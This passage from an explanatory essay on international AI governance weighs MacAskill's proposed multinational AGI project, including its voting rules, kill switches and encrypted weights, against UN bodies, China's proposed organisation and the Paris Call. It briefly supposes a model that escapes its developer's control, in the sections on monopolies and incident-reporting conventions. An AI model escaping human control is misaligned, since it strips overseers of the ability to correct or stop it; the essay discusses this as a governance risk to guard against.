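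The summary of the proposal adds a second safeguard by requiring six of the nine founders to agree to a major decision. The United States would then need the support of five other founders, however the project sold its equity. But the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. Because it counts amendments as major decisions, a United States with 67.5% of the votes could rewrite the rules by itself. The United States could also decide which countries were in good standing.

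This is probably a drafting mistake, and adding the missing sentence would fix it. Intelsat's 1964 rule would also work. It required a fixed number of votes beyond the largest member's, so the United States always needed allies, however large its share became. Intelsat also applied its rule to budgets, which are missing from MacAskill's list of major decisions. Under his proposal, the United States could therefore set the project's budget alone, but a policy on safely developing more powerful models would need two-thirds of the vote.

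### Whether the United States would join

Other countries could offer the United States money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. MacAskill accepts that many of these threats look unlikely today. He expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that whoever builds it first could leave everyone else powerless.

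Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share a technology in which it leads, even without much pressure from its allies. But Intelsat's satellites needed foreign ground stations, whereas an American AI company can serve customers abroad over the internet. However, the United States depends on its allies more for chips than it did for satellites, which gives the Netherlands and Japan some bargaining power.

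Recent events are discouraging for this proposal. When the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it refused to exempt Britain, one of the nine proposed founders. But that dispute concerned two products, and most American leaders may not yet expect AGI in MacAskill's sense. Fear of a much more powerful system could make them more willing to cooperate, or more determined to keep it for themselves.

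The American companies would also have to accept the project. It would end their freedom to train their own frontier models, and any company it did not hire would lose much of its purpose. In 1962 Congress won over the telecommunications companies partly by letting them own half of COMSAT. AI companies could buy equity in the new project, but without votes.

MacAskill argues that the plan would appeal to Washington because it would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". That dominance is also the plan's main weakness abroad. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have learned from nuclear history, cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals cannot be expected to see such a proposal as fair. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. China could buy equity in the AI project,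 but the United States would have a majority from the start.

The allies might accept unequal terms if the alternative were no influence. European governments did so when they joined Intelsat in 1964. Intelsat's first agreement was temporary, as the draft AI treaty would be. The AI project's members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But the European governments expected to be stronger when they renegotiated. If AGI greatly increased American power, the United States would have little reason to give up votes afterwards.

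### Whether a monopoly would slow the race

Like Bostrom's AGI Corp, the project could pause without being overtaken if it had no close rival. MacAskill thinks even pauses of a few months could be very valuable once AI is improving itself quickly. The larger training runs are meant to create the lead that makes these pauses possible.

Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold every two years. At that rate, the project could pause for roughly a year before a rival using a third as much computing caught up through better methods alone, or roughly two years before a rival using a tenth as much did. Either rival would catch up sooner if it also bought more chips, and almost immediately if its spies stole the weights.

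Such a lead could be very expensive. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, even without the project, and doubts that governments would easily agree to pay ten times that. The growth rate that Abecassis and colleagues use implies that the largest run will cost only about $40 billion in 2030. At that cost, nine rich countries could afford a run costing ten times as much, but by MacAskill's estimate the American share of such a run would be more than $5 trillion.

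The project would also speed up AI development at first, as MacAskill admits. He would accept getting AGI sooner if its developers had more control over when to stop. That would be reasonable if the project did stop, but members that had spent so much money on it would want results. China might also respond to a much larger Western project by expanding its own. The race between American companies would then become a race between two blocs, each of which might fear defeat more than a company fears losing customers.

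A monopoly would therefore slow development most if China joined or accepted a limit that inspectors could check. Without China, the project could still stop its own members from undercutting one another, but it would need to keep control of the chip supply. Intelsat's monopoly weakened after Europe built rockets, and China is trying to make its own advanced chips.

### Whether shared switches would bind the host

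The kill switches and the divided key are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres on its soil once they contain AGI. They improve on the 1946 plan, under which other countries could have responded to the seizure of a plant but could not have switched it off.

The divided key protects weights in storage, but a data centre has to decrypt them and load them into its chips to answer a question. If the American army seized a working data centre, it might be able to copy the weights without the other founders' parts of the key. Baruch thought the world would have up to a year's warning after someone seized a uranium plant, but there might be no warning after the seizure of a data centre. Specialised chips can keep weights encrypted outside the processor, but the attacker here would be a state with plenty of time and physical possession of the machines.

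A kill switch would have to be triggered before the soldiers disconnected it. A switch like Bostrom's, which stops the machines unless messages keep arriving from abroad, would be safer because cutting the cable would turn them off. To resist tampering, the switch would have to be built into the chips, and Ansari says such switches still need research.

The founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to use a switch. If one were enough, New Zealand's government could shut down a service that hospitals around the world depended on, or threaten to. If six had to agree, the United States and three other founders could block a shutdown. MacAskill does not specify a number, and his draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the divided key.

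He doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and offers a weaker version that Lukas Finnveden suggested. Each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy them if another country broke the agreement. If the chips were on the owner's territory, the owner could destroy them without facing a foreign army. But the United States would keep its half of the computing power, so destroying the other chips would punish it for taking over the project but not prevent the takeover.

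The distribution of data centres may provide better protection than the switches. If the United States seized its half of the data centres, the other eight founders could still combine their parts of the key and run the models on the remaining half, so neither side would have a monopoly. This would work only if those eight kept complete copies of the weights and had engineers who could run them, but most of the project's engineers might work in California.

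### Whether one developer is safer than several

MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single democracy is. Each government fears domination by the others, so it will insist on checks. Few democratic leaders want to rule as autocrats, and most leaders in a group are unlikely to want to at the same time.

Suppose each founder has a one in ten chance of having such a leader. A purely American project would then face a 10% risk. If the chances were independent, the risk that at least six of the nine founders had such leaders at once would be about one in 16,000. They are not independent, since the same economic crisis or political movement can affect many countries. The calculation also assumes that the project cannot act without the agreement of six founders. If the treaty had no such rule and the United States had two-thirds of the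 votes, the risk would be 10% again.

A monopoly would also remove the protection that customers get from competition. The European Commission could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused it access to Mythos, but a customer refused by the only developer would have to persuade a board on which most countries had no seat. One hidden flaw in the project's model could affect everyone who used it. Spies and plotters would also know where to find the world's most capable AI.

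However, a single careless developer could release a model that helps terrorists or escapes human control, and adding developers makes it more likely that one of them will be careless. A monopoly makes the most sense if the main threat is an accident during a race, and the least if the main threat is a government or company abusing its power.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about the project since he first drafted the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself fairly gradually, and that companies will make their models reliable because customers demand it. If so, a pause of a few months would matter less, and there would be less reason to accept the risks of a monopoly.

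## Bodies open to every state

Kenya would own about 0.07% of MacAskill's international project and have no seat on its board. It has one of the 193 votes in the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, or about 0.5%, which is close to its share of the world's population. That share is fairer, but the Assembly is much weaker than the project would be, because it owns no chips, trains no models and cannot give OpenAI orders.

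### The 118 countries

In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven major non-UN international initiatives on AI. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of them. Most of the 118 are in the Global South, as Mills notes in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (2026). The G7 countries took part in all seven initiatives.

Kenya is not one of the 118 because it, like China, signed the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Six of the seven initiatives produced statements of principle, and the Council of Europe's produced a treaty. Uganda and Burundi, which joined none, therefore missed out on little direct power, but they had no part in the drafting, which can matter later. For example, the EU's AI Act takes its definition of an AI system largely from the OECD, and every developer that sells in Europe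 has to work with that definition.

A coalition could invite some of these countries and leave out the rest, whereas any government can join a universal body without an invitation. If every state has accepted a rule, a careless developer cannot legally escape it by moving abroad, as it could escape a coalition's rules by leaving the member countries. A universal body can also negotiate with the Chinese government as a member, while a club of American allies can do little about Chinese laboratories except keep chips from them.

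However, a body that cannot choose its members will struggle to keep secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government about the weaknesses they had found in widely used encryption. Telling 193 governments, several of which run large hacking operations, would have been close to publishing those weaknesses. For the same reason, no universal body could safely give every member the weights of a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos. Such a body could leave sensitive work to a small secretariat, as the IAEA does with its inspectors' detailed findings, but most members would then have to trust people whose work they could not check.

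### The UN's panel and Dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with civilian AI, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It did so without a vote, and the European Union welcomed the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write an annual assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The assessment may inform policy but not prescribe it. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award. According to a United Nations transcript, the panel may also brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

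Governments were less united when they appointed the members. In February 2026 the Assembly approved António Guterres's list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) quotes the American delegate, who called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but asked its members to publish their rules for using evidence and settling disagreements.

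Guterres said the panel would let every state "engage on an equal footing", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). States are on an equal footing for published research, since a diplomat from Burundi will get the same report as one from the United States. But American officials also examine unreleased models, and the panel has no right to see them or to demand a developer's test results. Bengio had already chaired the International AI Safety Report, a similar review by about 100 experts with the backing of some 30 countries. The UN panel has a wider membership and a broader subject. China, for instance, has urged it to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a core issue.

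The panel presents its reports at the Dialogue, according to a United Nations announcement. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners attend. The founding resolution, quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), scheduled the first session alongside an existing AI summit in Geneva and the second alongside a UN science forum. The first Dialogue met for two days in July 2026, after months of consultations on several continents, and the second will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

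The Dialogue's main product so far is an 18-page summary that its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) lists child protection among its recurring themes. The summary is the co-chairs' own, so it does not bind any government. The next co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on the main priorities, which would commit governments slightly more.

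| Body | Who decides | What it can produce | Rights over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 40 experts | Reports on existing research | None, beyond reading what others disclose |
| Global Dialogue | Nobody, since it takes no votes | A summary by its co-chairs | None |
| General Assembly | 193 states with one vote each | Resolutions that do not bind members | None |
| Security Council | 15 states, of which five have a veto | Binding orders, including sanctions | None now, but it could order inspections or a ban |

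The only UN body that can give orders is therefore the one from which most states are absent.

### China's proposed organisation

China has supported both the UN and an organisation of its own. In 2024 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", as reported in Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific countries that autumn. In October 2026 China released a document called the Xiong'an Vision, which Mills describes as favouring rules centred on the UN and more cooperation with developing countries on open-source AI.

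In July 2025 the Chinese government said the organisation's purpose was to cooperate on innovation, help countries with less AI, and coordinate rules. None of these requires a right to inspect a developer or stop a model. The most useful thing the organisation could offer is help using China's open-weight models. A clinic in Nairobi can already download one for free, but through the organisation it might also get an engineer to install it.

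An organisation can be open to every state and still work as a coalition if many states choose not to join. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed in 2013, suggests how this might turn out. It had 57 founding members, including Britain, Germany, France and Australia, even though the United States had discouraged its allies from joining. The bank is based in Beijing, and China has about 26% of the votes. The most important decisions need 75%, so China can block them alone.

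American allies might be more cautious about AI than about roads and dams, because AI is closer to military power. But a government that lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June has a reason to want a second supplier. Before joining, it would need to know how the organisation allocated votes and who could dismiss its director. A headquarters in Shanghai would matter more if the organisation hosted models or kept records of every member's chips than if it only ran training courses.

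### Guterres's deadline

On 23 November 2026, at the summit in Barbados that also discussed regional chip pools, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework to include the whole world and to ensure that people keep control of the technology. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) reports that he also called for independent oversight.

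Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the idea after that. Every government will be able to discuss it at the Dialogue in May, but only for two days.

States can reach a narrow agreement within a year. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union at first told its neighbours nothing. Five months later, the IAEA's members adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross a border, and it came into force that October. An equivalent for AI might require governments to warn one another when a model escapes its developer's control or someone steals its weights.

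Such a convention would fall well short of independent oversight. The 1986 text relies on each state to report its own accidents, and governments accepted it only after a disaster had shown them the danger of not reporting. Oversight of AI would mean letting outsiders into laboratories before anything had gone wrong. The IAEA took about three and a half years to open after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, even though he led the country with the most advanced nuclear technology.

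### A UN agency for AGI

The most ambitious official proposal came from the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. It asked a panel of experts what the UN should do about AGI. Jerome Glenn, who runs a think tank called the Millennium Project, chaired the panel, and its members included Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Millennium Project defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can learn, rewrite its own code and solve new problems on its own at least as well as people can. Unlike MacAskill's definition, this one does not depend on cost.

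The panel's report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), asked the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider four measures:

- An observatory would track progress towards AGI and warn governments of dangers.
- A certification system would identify AGI systems that met agreed standards of safety.
- A framework convention would set goals and sort risks into levels, with stronger international measures for the higher ones.
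- A feasibility study would examine whether to create a UN agency.

The order is sensible because the observatory could start with published information while governments argued about the rest. But governments would already know about any new ability that a company had announced, so to give them useful notice the observatory would soon need a right to inspect, or at least prompt reports from developers.

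Certificates would matter only if governments or large customers refused to use uncertified systems. The convention could require governments to refuse them. It could also set limits that no developer may cross. These would amount to a veto over models, but member states would have to enforce it.

The report is vaguest about the agency, for which it recommends only a study. It mentions the IAEA as a possible model but accepts that AGI would be harder to govern than nuclear energy. It doesn't specify who would sit on the agency's board, what the agency would cost or whether it would ever run its own models. MacAskill's objections to a UN project matter less here, because this agency would be more like an inspectorate than a developer, and an inspectorate gains more from including every state. If it took as long to set up as the IAEA did, an agency first proposed in May 2025 would open at the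 end of 2028.

### The vote of November 2026

In November, Russia proposed a draft resolution on the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. The Assembly's Second Committee, an economic committee on which every UN member sits, approved the text by 79 votes to 57. The UN counted 47 abstentions, while Russian reports gave 42. The UN's figure implies that 183 states took part, which matches the turnout for another text the committee approved at the time.

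The non-binding draft had 13 paragraphs. It affirmed the UN's central role in coordinating discussion of AI and called for transfers of technology, support for different languages and cultures, stronger "digital sovereignty" and help for countries with less access to technology. One paragraph required respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, largely gives the account of Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov. Other countries complained during the talks that the draft set up parallel negotiations, quoted selectively from the Dialogue's summary and paid too much attention to open-source technology. Chumakov said that Russia removed the most disputed passages.

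The United States still objected that the text favoured some technologies and approaches over others, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), an account of the UN's press release. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Chumakov told Sputnik, in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), that Western countries were looking for pretexts to delay, and that the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without a few states and companies dictating to them.

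Both explanations have merit. The Dialogue's summary binds nobody because the co-chairs alone are responsible for it. But if the Assembly adopts selected parts of it as a resolution, other states can cite those parts as the will of the UN, so a complaint about selective quotation is not only procedural. Cuba's argument that developing countries need a real part in making the rules is also hard to dismiss, because 118 states took part in none of the seven earlier initiatives.

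Earlier UN decisions on AI had much broader support. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the first two resolutions passed by consensus, and that China was one of 123 co-sponsors of the American resolution.

| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Consensus |
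| July 2024 | Chinese-led resolution on access to AI | Consensus |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Dialogue | Consensus |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining |
| November 2026 | Russian-led text on the panel and the Dialogue, in committee | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstaining |

The table probably overstates how far support for the UN's role fell within a year. The European Union, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland all welcomed the panel in February but opposed the Russian text in November. Many governments evidently objected to this draft, or to Russia as its author during the war in Ukraine, and might support a similar text from Brazil or Kenya. American opposition looks more likely to last, because the United States also voted against the panel.

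The numbers are a bad sign for any proposal that costs money. Under the UN Charter, a budget question needs the support of two-thirds of the states that vote for or against it. The Russian text got 79 of 136 votes, or 58%, and would have needed 91 if it had been a budget question. The United States, Japan, Britain and the members of the European Union also pay more than half of the UN's regular budget. A majority of poorer countries could call for a UN agency without them, but would find it hard to pay for one.

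After the committee's vote, the full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. The same states vote there, so the result should be similar unless many of those that abstained change their minds.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, about two weeks before the UN vote, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

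This text is not much stronger than the UN's, although it should have been if small groups could agree on more than large ones. It is more specific, and the companies that signed it can keep its promises themselves, whereas a UN resolution has to work through governments. But a company can decide that a test is not "appropriate", and nobody can overrule it. Both leading states, the United States and China, and two of the five leading developers, Google and Meta, did not sign.

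The number of signatories therefore only partly explains why agreements are weak. Because signing is voluntary, any signatory can insist on weaker wording, whether there are 16 or 193. The 21 countries that called for mandatory testing in September asked for more, but a small group makes strong commitments most easily when others have to meet them, and most of these countries have no frontier developer to test.

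The two kinds of agreement could still help each other. If the Paris signatories learned how to share alerts about incidents, the UN could offer the same system to everyone, just as the OECD's definition of AI spread to countries that had not written it. But a government that joins a finished system has less influence over it than one that helped design it, which was the advisory body's complaint.

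### Whether inclusion makes a body legitimate

Legitimacy here means that people accept decisions they dislike because they accept who made them and how. The Center on International Cooperation sees legitimacy as the UN's main advantage over the G7, the OECD and the AI summits, because all countries take part on formally equal terms. It also warns that this openness makes it hard to agree on anything beyond "the lowest common denominator".

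Giving every state an equal vote represents people unequally. The 97 least populous UN members are a majority of the Assembly but have less than 5% of the world's population. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India. If a government does not hold free elections, its vote may not represent its people at all. MacAskill's project would divide half of its reserved equity by population. This is fairer to a large poor country like India, but the project would give such countries almost no power.

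A vote is also of limited use to a government that cannot afford to take part properly. EconoTimes reports that Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured the money for the poorest countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. A UN member can lose its vote in the Assembly if it owes two full years of contributions. The United Nations noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough to get below that limit when the Assembly appointed the panel in February.

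Supporters of universal bodies often point to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which every UN member has ratified. Inclusion probably helped, but the treaty also gave countries practical reasons to join. Richer members paid developing countries' costs, and members stopped trading in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. This suggests an AI treaty would need money for its poorer members and some penalty for staying outside. The countries that export chips could impose the penalty, but they are mostly the United States and its allies.

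### Slowness and vetoes

The UN's advisory body published its report in September 2024. The Assembly created the panel 11 months later and appointed its members six months after that. The first Dialogue met in July 2026, 22 months after the report recommended the two bodies, neither of which has any powers. Binding agreements usually take longer. Members of the World Health Organization, another universal body, negotiated for about three and a half years before adopting a pandemic agreement in May 2025, and they left the hardest subject, the sharing of dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex.

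The UN can also move quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. It was fast because 15 governments decided for everyone, which gave up the inclusion that is supposed to make the UN legitimate. The Council could act only because none of its five permanent members objected. The United States, one of those five, has called even a panel of scientists on AI an overreach.

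States can avoid vetoes by adopting treaties by majority vote. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with only the Netherlands voting against. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the vote or has joined since, and the treaty has not eliminated any warheads. An AI treaty without the United States and China would probably do equally little to limit frontier models, though its members could still agree on how to regulate the models sold to them.

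The Montreal Protocol has a better compromise. If its members cannot agree on tighter limits for a chemical the treaty already controls, two-thirds of those voting can impose them on everyone. The two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can outvote the other and no single state has a veto. The Russian text would almost certainly have failed under this rule, because so many of the richer countries voted against it.

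Designing such a rule for AI is harder because power is so concentrated. Suppose a decision needed two-thirds of all members and also the support of states with more than half of the world's AI compute. The United States would have a veto, because about 72% of recent compute is on its territory. If the second group were instead the ten states with the most compute, each with one vote, the United States could be outvoted and would then probably leave. The IAEA has a milder version of this arrangement, in which its 35-member board reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology but no member has a veto.

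### Authoritarian governments

Critics also fear that a universal body would help authoritarian states write the rules. In the Russian text, "digital sovereignty" can mean independence from Microsoft, which many democracies want, or a government's right to censor what its people read. North Korea could co-sponsor the paragraph on human rights because nobody would check whether it complied.

Governments with bad human rights records have protected one another at the UN. In October 2022, its Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on China's treatment of the Uyghurs. If members of a universal AI agency protected one another in the same way, the agency might certify a surveillance system as safe because it worked reliably. It would also employ officials from countries that steal technology, which would be especially dangerous if those officials could see model weights.

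Authoritarian states do not always get their way, though. A week before that vote, the members of the International Telecommunication Union elected an American over a Russian as its new head, by 139 votes to 25 in a secret ballot. The Russian whom Ukraine objected to is one of 40 members of the scientific panel. Public rules for how the panel uses evidence, which Britain requested, would help the other 39 resist pressure from any government, including their own.

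Keeping authoritarian governments out of an international body would not stop them from building AI, and a limit on dangerous training runs would achieve little without China. The American and Chinese governments can disagree about censorship and both want to keep terrorists from making a biological weapon. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed about little, but they worked together through the World Health Organization to eradicate smallpox.

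A universal body might therefore do best by dealing with a few dangers that every government fears and leaving free speech and surveillance to national law or to coalitions. But that would disappoint many of the people it was meant to include. A Ugandan journalist may have more to fear from her own government's use of AI than from a foreign laboratory, and an agency that avoided the subject to keep its members together would not help her.
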